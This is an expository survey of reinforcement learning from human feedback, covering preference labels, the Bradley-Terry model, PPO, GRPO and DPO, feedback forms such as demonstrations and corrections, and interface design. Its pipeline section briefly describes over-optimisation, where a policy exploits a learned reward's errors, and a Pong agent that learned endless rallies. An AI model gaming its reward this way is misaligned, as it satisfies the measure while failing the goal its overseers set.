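# Training agents with human feedback beyond preference labels

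## How preference labels train an agent, and what they leave out

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains robots, game-playing programs and language models on people's judgements of their behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores what the agent does. An engineer can write one for a game that keeps score, but writing one for "clean the table" or "give a helpful answer" is much harder. A formula that only approximates the goal often produces behaviour that scores well without achieving the goal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as an approach in which a person, instead of a formula, sets the objective and refines it during training. Most often, the person compares two outputs and marks the better one, and this mark is called a preference label.

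### Policies, rewards and advantages

At each step, an agent observes a state, takes an action and arrives in a new state. The sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. The policy is the rule that picks the actions, usually a neural network that turns a state into a probability for every possible action. A reward is a number that scores a step, and the rewards along a trajectory add up to its return, often with later rewards counting for less. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

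*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how language models fit this frame. The state is the prompt plus the text the model has produced so far. The action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), which Meta's LLaMA models pick from a vocabulary of 32,000. The policy is the model itself. The next state is always the old text with the new token added, whereas a robot's actions can have unpredictable results. The model usually receives a single reward, when the answer is complete, because people rarely judge unfinished text.

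Most RLHF systems train by policy gradients: the agent tries things, and the algorithm shifts the network's weights so that actions that turned out well become more probable. "Well" needs a yardstick. A return of 7 is good news for a policy that usually gets 3 and bad news for one that usually gets 9. The yardstick is the advantage, which is the return that follows an action minus the return the policy gets on average from the same state. The weights then move in the direction

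average over sampled actions of [ advantage × gradient of log π(action | state) ]

where π(action | state) is the probability the policy gives to the action. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction of change in the weights that raises that probability fastest. A positive advantage pushes the probability up and a negative one pushes it down.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the usual algorithm for language models, trains a second network to predict the average reward, often one as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which doesn't need this second network. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 4, 4, 2 and 2, the mean is 3, the standard deviation is 1, and the advantages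 are +1, +1, −1 and −1. With 64 answers per question, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

In the basic version, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training penalizes a sound step in a wrong solution along with the rest. If all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

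### The standard pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which set the pattern for language models.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning. A team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, which are full answers of the kind the model should give, and the training set covered about 13,000 prompts. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to give each token of a demonstration a higher probability, given the tokens before it. The model learns to imitate the demonstrations, but they don't show it which of two imperfect answers is better.

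Next came the labels. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. On these pairs Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model, a language model whose output is a single number where the next token would normally be. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the numbers to the choices:

P(person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

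Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two outputs. If the rewards are equal, the person picks each output half the time. If they differ by 1, the person picks the higher-reward output 73% of the time. A gap of 2 raises this to 88%, and a gap of 3 to 95%. Chess ratings work the same way. Training the reward model means finding the rewards that make the labels people gave as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the probabilities.

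The formula also implies that people almost never err when the gap is large, but they err more often than that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on people's comparisons of short video clips. To allow for such errors, it assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however obvious the right choice.

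The last stage is reinforcement learning. InstructGPT wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels, the reward model scored them, and PPO updated the policy. The quantity to maximise was not the bare score but

r(answer) − λ × log( π(answer | prompt) / π₀(answer | prompt) )

where π₀ is the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over answers, the second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has drifted from its starting point. The penalty is there because the reward model has learned from a narrow range of answers. Far from that range its scores are guesses, and an optimiser is very good at finding the guesses that are too high. Over-optimisation is the name for training so hard against a learned reward that its score rises while true quality falls.

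When Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to play Pong using only labels collected at the start of training, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played rallies that never ended. They fixed this by continuing to ask people for new labels as the agent's behaviour changed.

The pipeline worked well enough that contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. The labels were less reliable than that figure suggests. Two contractors agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time, and reward models correctly predicted the choices of people whose labels were not in their training data about 70% of the time.

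*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO, which optimises the same objective using the same preference labels, but without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(answer | prompt) × exp(r(answer)/λ). Solving this for the reward gives r(answer) = λ log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so that term cancels and the labels can train the policy directly. Each update makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, and the update is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising and single-turn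 dialogue.

Preference training is now one of several training stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) places it between supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is used when answers can be checked for correctness. Preference training covers style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

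### What a label leaves out

Suppose someone asks a chatbot at what temperature water boils on the summit of Everest. In one answer, the chatbot correctly gives about 70 °C, but in a hesitant and slightly tedious tone. In the other, it confidently claims that water boils at 100 °C everywhere. A person picks the second, perhaps because they believed it, or perhaps because they noticed the mistake but couldn't stand the first answer's tone. The label is the same in either case. A reward model could fit that label equally well by rewarding confidence or by rewarding the false number. Only other pairs, in which tone and accuracy vary separately, can show which of the two people prefer.

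A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, and usually less. If either answer was equally likely to be better, and the person picks correctly 73% of the time, the label carries only about 0.16 bits about which answer is better. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) find it surprising that training on so little information works as well as it does.

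The Everest case is invented, but people do confuse tone with truth in this way. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers score answers from 1 to 5 and another group mark specific errors in the same answers. Refusing to answer lowered scores the most, and factual errors lowered them far less. They then prompted models to write either assertively or cautiously, and compared the crowdworkers' error marks with their own careful annotations. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answer sounded assertive. Overall scores also rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although good answers may seem more assertive. The study collected scores rather than pairwise labels, but a person comparing two answers could make the same mistake.

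Asking people in advance what they value does not supply what preference labels leave out. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 answers from 21 language models, rated by 1,396 people who had first stated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey never mentioned, tracked the ratings at least as closely as text-based measures of the qualities it did mention. People's written comments were more informative than their stated priorities. Those who asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight in their ratings, whereas stated priorities did not predict that weight. However, personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

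A preference label also doesn't record how much better the chosen answer was. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) includes a case where one answer followed the instruction and the other did not, and a ranking records that pair the same way it would record two nearly equal answers. A Bradley-Terry model can estimate the size of the gap only indirectly, from how consistently people choose across many comparisons. The label doesn't show where in an answer something went wrong, either.

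Annotators often know what a preference label leaves out and could explain it. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset, they justified each preference in a sentence or two, averaging 215 characters. The standard reward-model loss does not take these justifications as input.

Despite these limits, preference labels are a reasonable choice. Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them, and contractors needed only 3 to 5 seconds per comparison. A person can also recognise a good backflip without being able to do one or steer a robot through one. Because labels work and take little human time, any richer form of feedback has to be useful enough to justify the extra time it takes.

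### The other forms of feedback

People can give an agent much more than a label:

- Evaluative feedback is a score, button press or mark that judges one piece of behaviour on its own.
- In a demonstration, a person does the whole task for the agent to learn from.
- In a takeover, a person seizes control of the agent partway through a task.
- In an edit, a person rewrites part of the agent's text or code. (Takeovers and edits are the two main kinds of correction.)
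- A critique is a written or spoken account of what is wrong or right with an output and how to improve it.
- Descriptive feedback is a general statement about which features of behaviour are good or bad, such as "stay away from the table edge".
- A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for grading outputs.
- Ordinary users also leave signals without meaning to teach anything, for instance when they reply to a chatbot by rephrasing their question.

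One way to compare these forms of feedback is by their choice sets, the options a person is assumed to have chosen from. The choice set is two items for a preference label and every possible trajectory for a demonstration.

Some of these forms of feedback are older than RLHF. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone presented TAMER, which trains agents on people's button presses. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two research groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to deep neural networks in 2017. Their best-known result is a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, given in under an hour. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) combined demonstrations at the start with preference labels during training. Developers then applied preference-based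 training to language models, and for some years "human feedback" in practice mostly meant rankings and pairwise labels.

Recent work has turned to text feedback. Song and colleagues place it between a bare score and a full demonstration, since a comment can point to an error or suggest a fix but takes less work than writing out the whole answer. The comment is available only during training, so the model has to learn from it well enough to answer new questions without it. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) tackles the same problem with runtime errors and judges' evaluations as its text. On hard problems with a pass-or-fail reward, its method was as likely as repeated sampling to find a solution, but needed only a third as many attempts. Human comments can be vaguer or less accurate than error messages, however, so a method that learns well from a compiler may still struggle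 with them.

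## Choosing a form of feedback by what it tells the learner

Researchers have mostly studied preference labels, demonstrations and shoves to a robot's arm separately, with a different learning method for each. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that one formula covers most such forms of feedback. Before asking for a piece of feedback, a designer can use the formula to work out how much that feedback would narrow down what the person wants.

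### Feedback as a choice

Whatever a person does to teach an agent, the formula treats it as a pick from a choice set. A grounding function, written ψ, turns each option in the set into the trajectory it stands for. It is needed because a reward function scores trajectories, and has no score for a button press or a shove. The person picks option c with probability

P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / (sum of exp(β × r(ψ(c′))) over every option c′ in the choice set)

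where r is the reward the person cares about and β is the reliability parameter. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows, they pick the best option more and more often. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula for preference labels.

We can justify the exponential by supposing that people settle for "good enough", so that their choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and the exponential is the one that adds no further assumption (the one with maximum entropy). A bigger shortfall means a smaller β. The examples below take β as given, though in practice someone has to fit it to real people's choices.

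For five common forms, the choice sets and groundings are:

| Form | Choice set | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Itself |
| Correction by pushing a robot's arm | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
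| Approval press | Approve or disapprove | Approve: what the robot did. Disapprove: what the person had expected it to do |
| Switching the agent off | Switch off or do nothing | Off: the path so far, then standing still. Nothing: the path the robot was going to take |

When a person presses a button to approve or disapprove of what an agent does, the agent receives +1 or −1. These numbers still need interpretation, because people reward and punish an agent relative to what they expected of it. The same behaviour can earn approval on Monday and disapproval on Friday, once the person has come to expect more.

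Under this reading, even switching a robot off is a comparison, because it shows that the person preferred the robot standing still to whatever it was about to do. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) also uses the timing of the stop. In its model, the chance of a stop at each step rises with the agent's accumulated mistakes, with older mistakes counting for less. A learner can therefore also draw conclusions from the steps at which the person didn't stop the agent.

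Instructions can also be treated as choices among alternatives. A robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay still would probably have said "stay there". A learner that considers what else the person could have said can rule out that meaning.

### Three paths across a room

To update its beliefs with Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies its prior belief in each candidate reward by the formula's probability of the observed choice under that reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

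Suppose a robot can cross a room by three paths. Under hypothesis 1 its owner cares about speed, and the paths have rewards 2, 1 and 0. Under hypothesis 2 the owner wants to protect the carpet, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The robot starts out undecided between the two, and β = 1.

| What the owner does | Probability under hypothesis 1 | Probability under hypothesis 2 | Belief in hypothesis 2 afterwards |
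|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates path 3 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Prefers path 3 to path 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Prefers path 2 to path 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Demonstrates path 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

A full demonstration of path 3 teaches the robot exactly as much as one click on the most informative pair. A click on a less informative pair teaches it less, so the designer must choose the question as well as the form of feedback, and must do so before knowing the answer. Averaged over the possible answers, asking the owner to compare paths 1 and 3 yields 0.47 bits about which hypothesis is true, a demonstration yields 0.36, and comparing paths 1 and 2 yields 0.16. The demonstration yields less than the best comparison because the owner may demonstrate path 2, which both hypotheses explain equally well.

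Real tasks have far more than three paths, so a demonstration is evidence against a huge number of alternatives at once. Jeon and colleagues tested the trade-off in eight small grid worlds where the colours of the squares set the reward. Their program could ask for a demonstration or a comparison, and it chose the question with the highest expected number of candidate rewards ruled out. Demonstrations ruled out a great deal at first and then little more. Comparisons worked more slowly but ended up more precise, and a mixture had both advantages. The Atari experiments used the same order, demonstrations first and then preference labels, but the researchers chose it by hand. The simulated person in the grid worlds never made a mistake, however, and the program counted questions rather than minutes of human time. A designer can subtract a penalty for human time and effort from each form's expected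 information, which could reverse the order if a demonstration is slow or difficult.

These inferences depend on using the right choice set, which nobody observes for most forms of feedback. Suppose a chair blocks path 3, and the owner demonstrates path 2 because it is the best one left. The robot's belief in hypothesis 2 should rise to 0.73, but it stays at 0.50 if the robot doesn't know about the chair. A wrong choice set can also move the belief in the wrong direction. Suppose the robot takes path 2 and the owner disapproves because they expected path 3. Belief in hypothesis 2 should again rise to 0.73, but it falls to 0.27 if the robot wrongly assumes the owner expected path 1.

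Demonstrations also pose a computational problem. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that their choice set is very large and possibly infinite, so the denominator of the formula can't be summed directly. A common workaround is to treat a demonstration as a series of choices, one action at a time, and to score each action by the best total reward still attainable after it. Baur and colleagues do this, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) also models demonstrations as choices of single state-action pairs.

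When people can choose between several forms of feedback, their choice is also evidence of what they want. In another grid world, Jeon and colleagues let a simulated person either correct a robot's path or switch it off. When every correction led through lava, switching the robot off was the sensible choice, and a robot that took this into account became more certain that lava was bad. But some people use whichever form is most convenient. When the simulated person chose the form at random, a robot that treated the choice as evidence did much worse than one that ignored it.

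### Six forms on the same tasks

The formula describes what feedback could teach if people chose as it assumes, but not whether an agent trained on that feedback would behave well. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained agents using six forms of feedback in ten environments. In six of the environments, simulated bodies learned to run, hop or swim. One of the others was a robot-arm task, and three were driving tasks.

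The data for each environment consisted of 10,000 segments of behaviour, each up to 50 steps long, from policies at different stages of training. Programs with access to the true reward and to expert policies supplied the feedback in place of people, so the results are weak evidence about feedback from real people. The reward models used either squared error, which penalises the gap between the predicted reward and a given number, or cross-entropy, the standard loss for preference labels.

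| Form | How the program produced it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Sorted segments into ten equal-width bands by total reward and scored them 1 to 10 | Squared error |
| Comparison | Preferred the segment with more reward, leaving out near-ties | Cross-entropy |
| Demonstration | Took an expert policy's segment and preferred it to random behaviour | Cross-entropy |
| Correction | Had an expert restart from the same state, and kept the result if it earned more than the original | Cross-entropy |
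| Description | Grouped similar state-action pairs into 10,000 clusters and reported each cluster's average reward | Squared error |
| Descriptive preference | Preferred the cluster with the higher average reward | Cross-entropy |

In theory, a demonstration should be treated as a choice among all possible trajectories, but Metz and colleagues compared it with only one alternative. They found that random behaviour worked better as that alternative than other imperfect attempts did.

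Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations worked best in Swimmer, a simulated swimming body. Other forms of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons in many environments, which is evidence against the common assumption that comparisons are the best form to collect. In three environments, agents trained on some forms performed as well as the expert policies. In others, including Swimmer and the four-legged Ant, agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

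The success of descriptions overstates how well they would work with people. Feedback about specific features does have a real advantage. A rating attaches one number to as many as 50 steps, and the reward model has to infer which of them earned it. A description avoids this problem by attaching a number to one kind of step. But the program giving the descriptions read out true average rewards for 10,000 clusters of joint angles and motor commands, which no person could do. Comparing equal numbers of labels also ignores how much work each form of feedback takes. Ten thousand comparisons take a few days of clicking, whereas 10,000 corrections require taking control of a robot 10,000 times.

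Reducing the number of labels hurt comparisons less than it hurt ratings and descriptions. This result is provisional because the rating bands and clusters still came from the full dataset.

Metz and colleagues then added errors of comparable size to each form of feedback. Descriptions were the most robust. Reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward than those trained on demonstrations, which agreed with it less to begin with. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final agent, especially with corrections, perhaps because it kept the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences.

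The kind of error matters too. Metz and colleagues added noise to the underlying rewards, so labels comparing nearly equal segments were the most likely to flip. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), which trains agents from comparisons alone, tested several kinds of error at the same 25% flip rate. Flips near ties barely affected its method, while random flips made it collapse. A tired annotator who misclicks on easy pairs may therefore do more damage than the noise Metz and colleagues used.

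They found that the accuracy of the reward model was a poor guide to the quality of the agent. In Humanoid, a simulated two-legged body, agents came close to expert performance although the learned rewards correlated weakly with the true one. In Ant, the correlation was high but the agents were mediocre. A reward function can rank the right behaviour highest even if most of its values are wrong, and one that is accurate on recorded segments can still overrate something the agent tries later. Comparing forms of feedback by how well their reward models predict held-out feedback takes little compute, but it can lead to the wrong choice.

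Metz and colleagues also combined all six forms by putting their reward models on a common scale and averaging the predictions. A second version gave more weight to models that were more certain. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged running body, the combination matched the best single form. In Walker2d, it did no better than the average single form, and sometimes worse. In a smaller pilot study on HalfCheetah, pairs of forms did better than either form alone unless one of them was corrections, the weakest form there, so adding a form can hurt.

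### Which is better, and by how much

Comparisons are ordinal feedback, which ranks outputs. Cardinal feedback also gives how much better one output is than another. Recent theory has helped clarify what a learner loses without this information.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm using only ordinal labels can always pick the model its developer would most prefer. In their proof, model A gives the better answer to one prompt and model B gives the better answer to another. Two developers agree on both judgements but disagree about which prompt matters more, so one wants A and the other wants B. Because their labels are identical, any such algorithm gives both developers the same model, and one of them gets the wrong one. In a case with three prompts, where A removes a dangerous medical error and B tidies the style of the other two answers,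 B wins two comparisons to one.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, reach a harsher conclusion for models that can't always tell which strategy a question calls for. Suppose a model has to answer three questions with the same strategy, and the strategies are worth the following amounts (the numbers are illustrative, the structure is theirs):

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
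|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

C is best overall but never comes first on any question. Standard RLHF behaves like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last. A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so training favours A. More labels don't help, because the labels are already perfect. Zhao and colleagues prove that for any model and any training algorithm, there is some objective on which this kind of loss is severe. In the worst case, the ratio of the best achievable value to the value obtained grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

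They suspect that careful reasoning is a strategy like C. A model that goes back to check its work does well across many problems, but the checking looks like padding on any problem it would have solved anyway. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they paired a correct answer that backtracked with one that didn't, and had Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between them in place of a human annotator. It chose the direct answer in a large majority of cases. Human annotators might be more patient, though giving the model the standard labelling instructions didn't change its preference.

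Real labels are noisy, so a Bradley-Terry model can infer the size of a gap from how consistently people choose. Earlier theoretical work showed that this can be enough to learn the best policy, which is an objection to both proofs. But the objection depends on people's error rates tracking how much they care. Whitfill and Slocum give a good reason to doubt that they do, because people would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over one with it nearly 100% of the time, and would choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice about as often, even though the medical choice matters more. Most datasets also contain each pair only once, so there is no frequency to measure. Zhao and colleagues add that the inference requires knowing the exact relationship between noise and preference strength in advance, and that their impossibility result still holds under a slightly different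 relationship.

It may be better to ask people directly how strong their preference is. A score from 1 to 5 doesn't measure this exactly, because a 5 doesn't mean five times as good as a 1. Baur and colleagues therefore treat ratings as ordinal. In their model, each rating means that the person's impression of quality fell between two thresholds, which need not be evenly spaced. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses the same kind of statistical model for labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", and reports consistent gains over methods that reduce those labels to yes or no.

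Whitfill and Slocum ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and train the reward model to make the difference in reward equal to that amount. The payments are hypothetical, and dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation puts generous and stingy annotators on the same scale. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such judgements, and reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain label. In a small test with models that differed on only three prompts, annotators also said which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured that model 90.27% of the time, compared with 83.29% for DPO on plain labels.

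The gain was smaller for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained on the real judgements. It gave the preferred answer 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% with DPO. When pairs counted in proportion to the stated payments, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. On pairs that differed only in style, it did worse than DPO, at 55.6% compared with 66.7%. The theory predicts this, because the payments shift effort from small improvements to large ones. Whether that trade-off is good depends on whether the stated amounts reflect what people care about.

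*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to worry about that. The researchers trained reward models to rank comparisons by strength of preference, and tried three measures of strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per comparison from a pool of 227 crowdworkers. Using agreement among the four annotators raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. Using the annotators' own statements that a preference was "clear" or "slight" added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Response time, which tends to be shorter for strong preferences, did poorly, perhaps because it included time annotators spent writing justifications. Agreement was the most useful signal, but it requires four labels per pair, and four people can agree completely about something trivial, such as a spelling mistake.

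Absolute scores can also be less reliable than comparisons. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* found that language-model judges were 7–10 percentage points more accurate when comparing outputs than when scoring them one at a time, and the gap was wider with the stronger judge. Scores also have a maximum, so when several outputs get 10 out of 10, the learner gets no information about which is best.

These results support collecting mostly comparisons and adding a little cardinal feedback. In Zhao and colleagues' setting, a number of cardinal questions proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of strategies is enough to keep the worst-case loss within a constant factor. These questions could ask annotators to flag terrible answers or say how large a particular gap is. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) supports a similar mixture because ratings take less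 effort than comparisons. In its experiments on synthetic data with a fixed budget, combining the two beat using either alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the program concentrated its comparisons on those items. The ratings gave a rough order for all the items, and the comparisons then distinguished between the best ones.

### A table for choosing

Information is only one consideration in choosing a form of feedback, since even the most informative form is useless if the person can't give it. The entries below assume that the person is cooperative and understands the task.

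| Form | What the learner gets | Skill and time | When a person can't give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference label | Which of two outputs is better, without the size of the gap or the reason | Seconds for short clips, longer for two long texts | They can't judge either output, or there is only one |
| Preference with strength | The order and an estimate of the gap | Slightly longer than a plain label | As above, or they have no sense of how much the difference matters |
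| Score or approval press | How one output measures up to the person's own standard | One click or number | They can't judge the output, or have no standard yet |
| Switching off | Evidence that stopping was better than going on, but no better course of action | Little skill, constant attention | Nobody is watching, or stopping is itself dangerous |
| Demonstration | A complete example of good behaviour, with little about situations the person never enters | Ability to do the task, and time to do all of it | They can't do the task or operate the robot |
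| Takeover | Roughly where behaviour went wrong, and what to do from there | Ability to do the rest of the task, plus constant attention | The agent moves too fast for them to step in |
| Edit | The exact place of a fault and a replacement | Enough skill to write the better version | They can see that the answer is wrong but don't know the right one |
| Critique | What is wrong, and often why or how to fix it | A sentence or more, and the ability to diagnose the fault | They can't put the problem into words |
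| Descriptive feedback | A rule that covers many situations at once | A sentence, and knowledge of which features matter | They can't name the features |
| Rubric | Separate criteria, often with weights | Expertise and drafting time at the start, little for each later output | Nobody can list in advance what makes an output good |
| Signals from ordinary users | Indirect hints that an answer helped or failed | No extra time | The agent has no users yet |

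## Designing the interface and the instructions

Once a designer has chosen a form of feedback, someone has to show people the behaviour, record their answers and turn them into numbers. Choices at each step can change how people answer, and so what the agent learns.

*RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) and *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describe open-source systems for collecting human feedback, with similar parts. A query sampler picks the behaviour to show, a viewer displays it and takes the person's response, and a translator stores the response in a standard format for training. RLHF-Blender was a prototype that its developers hadn't yet tried in a large user study. Yuan and colleagues used Uni-RLHF to collect labels for 30 tasks from about 100 crowdworkers.

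### Nine ways in which feedback differs

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) reviews 141 papers and sorts feedback along nine dimensions, which a designer can use as a list of decisions to make.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Intent | Judge the behaviour, instruct the agent, describe what matters, or no intent to teach (such as a grimace) |
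| Expression | Explicit, like a button press, or implicit, like a gesture that a program has to interpret |
| Engagement | The person volunteers the feedback, or the system requests it |
| Relation | One piece of behaviour on its own, or compared with another |
| Content level | A particular piece of behaviour, a general feature, or the person's own situation ("my eyesight is bad") |
| Actuality | Behaviour the person saw, or behaviour they imagined |
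| Time span | A single step, a segment, a whole episode, or the agent's behaviour in general |
| Size of the choice set | Two options, several, or infinitely many |
| Exclusivity | The only source of reward, or one of several |

To give a preference label, a person responds to a request by explicitly comparing two segments of behaviour they have observed. In a demonstration, the person instructs the agent by showing behaviour they came up with, without comparing it to anything else.

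Giving people fewer options should make their answers more consistent, but it limits what they can express. An open comment can express much more, but its meaning depends on the situation and the speaker. Metz and colleagues drew these expectations largely from earlier papers and did not run their own experiment to test them.

### What to show, and for how long

The simplest sampler picks clips at random. Both systems can also show newer or better behaviour as training goes on, or choose the clips whose labels would improve the reward model most. One way to find these is to train several reward models on the same labels and pick the pairs on which their predictions differ most.

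Yuan and colleagues tested this with 100 labels for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. People labelled 20 random pairs, then the 40 pairs with the most disagreement, and then another 40 after retraining. The resulting agent scored 63 on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert, compared with 43 when all the pairs were chosen at random. Both scores are averages of only three training runs. The paper also reports a gain on a maze task, but two of the three maze scores are identical to scores it gives elsewhere for agents trained on 2,000 labels, so they may be a copying error.

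Clips have to be long enough to judge. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), a study of human ratings, used clips of up to 200 steps because 50 steps were too few to assess the behaviour. Much longer clips make it harder for the reward model to learn. Uni-RLHF's clips of walking and running robots also have 200 steps, or four seconds of video. The comparison of six feedback forms in the previous section used segments of at most 50 steps, which a program can score exactly but a person might struggle to judge.

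Anything else on the screen can affect the answers too. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), using a driving game where each move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. Suppose one clip shows a car making three moves away from the goal and collecting two coins, and another shows it making three moves straight towards the goal. The first clip earns −1 and the second −3, so the first has the higher partial return, the sum of rewards within the clip. But the first car has to drive back, which leaves it 4 points worse off overall than if it had headed straight for the goal. This shortfall is called regret, and the second clip has none.

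Most RLHF algorithms assume that people compare partial returns. In one experiment, researchers taught all participants the game's rewards, then showed 39 of them each clip's partial return, 43 its regret, and 42 neither. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but their preferences became more consistent with whichever number they saw. A real interface couldn't display either number, because computing them requires the reward function that the feedback is used to learn. Still, the experiment shows that a score or progress bar added for convenience could change the labels.

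### Who starts the exchange

In most preference studies, the program picks the clips and the person answers, so the designer knows how the program chose what to ask. If people can comment whenever they like, they choose what to comment on, and those choices also carry information. Someone who volunteers a thumbs down probably feels strongly about it, and someone who watches without objecting may be satisfied. A learner that treats voluntary comments as a random sample of opinion will misjudge what people think.

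Giving people more control can also produce more labels. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that arranges clips in a tree of similar behaviours. The person selects two groups of clips and marks the better one, and the program turns that judgement into many pairwise labels. Ten people who work with reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes training Hopper with this interface and 21 minutes training it with ordinary pairs.

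Participants produced 86.7% more labels with groups than with pairs, and 10.8% of the group labels were wrong, compared with 12.8% of the pair labels. Agents trained with groups earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for pairs, but with ten participants this difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants found the group interface harder to use, and the person who trained the best agent with it called it more mentally demanding.

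The extra labels are less useful than the same number of separate judgements would be, because many of them come from the same judgement. In simulations with equal numbers of labels, comparing groups suggested by the program produced worse agents than comparing pairs. Groups chosen by the simulated person did better, but the simulated person used the true rewards to choose them.

If training stops for every question, either the agent or the person is always waiting. Uni-RLHF avoids this by putting clips in a queue, so people can label them while the agent keeps training. In one demonstration, the reward model retrained after every 50 new labels, and 200 labels were enough to teach a simulated walker to do repeated front flips.

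### Responses and their encoding

RLHF-Blender has a slider for ratings and lets people rank clips by dragging them into order. To correct an agent, a person selects a moment in a clip and enters a better action. People can also brush over the parts of an image that matter. RLHF-Blender's translator records which behaviour each response refers to, whether it concerns that behaviour or a general feature, what the person expressed, and details such as the time and the user. Robot demonstrations may also need a control device.

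Uni-RLHF stores five kinds of response:

| Response | What the person does | What the system stores | How training uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two clips, or "equal" | (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5) | Trains a reward model |
| Attributes | Compares two clips on several qualities, such as speed and stride | One such pair of numbers per quality | Trains a reward model that can target a chosen mix of qualities |
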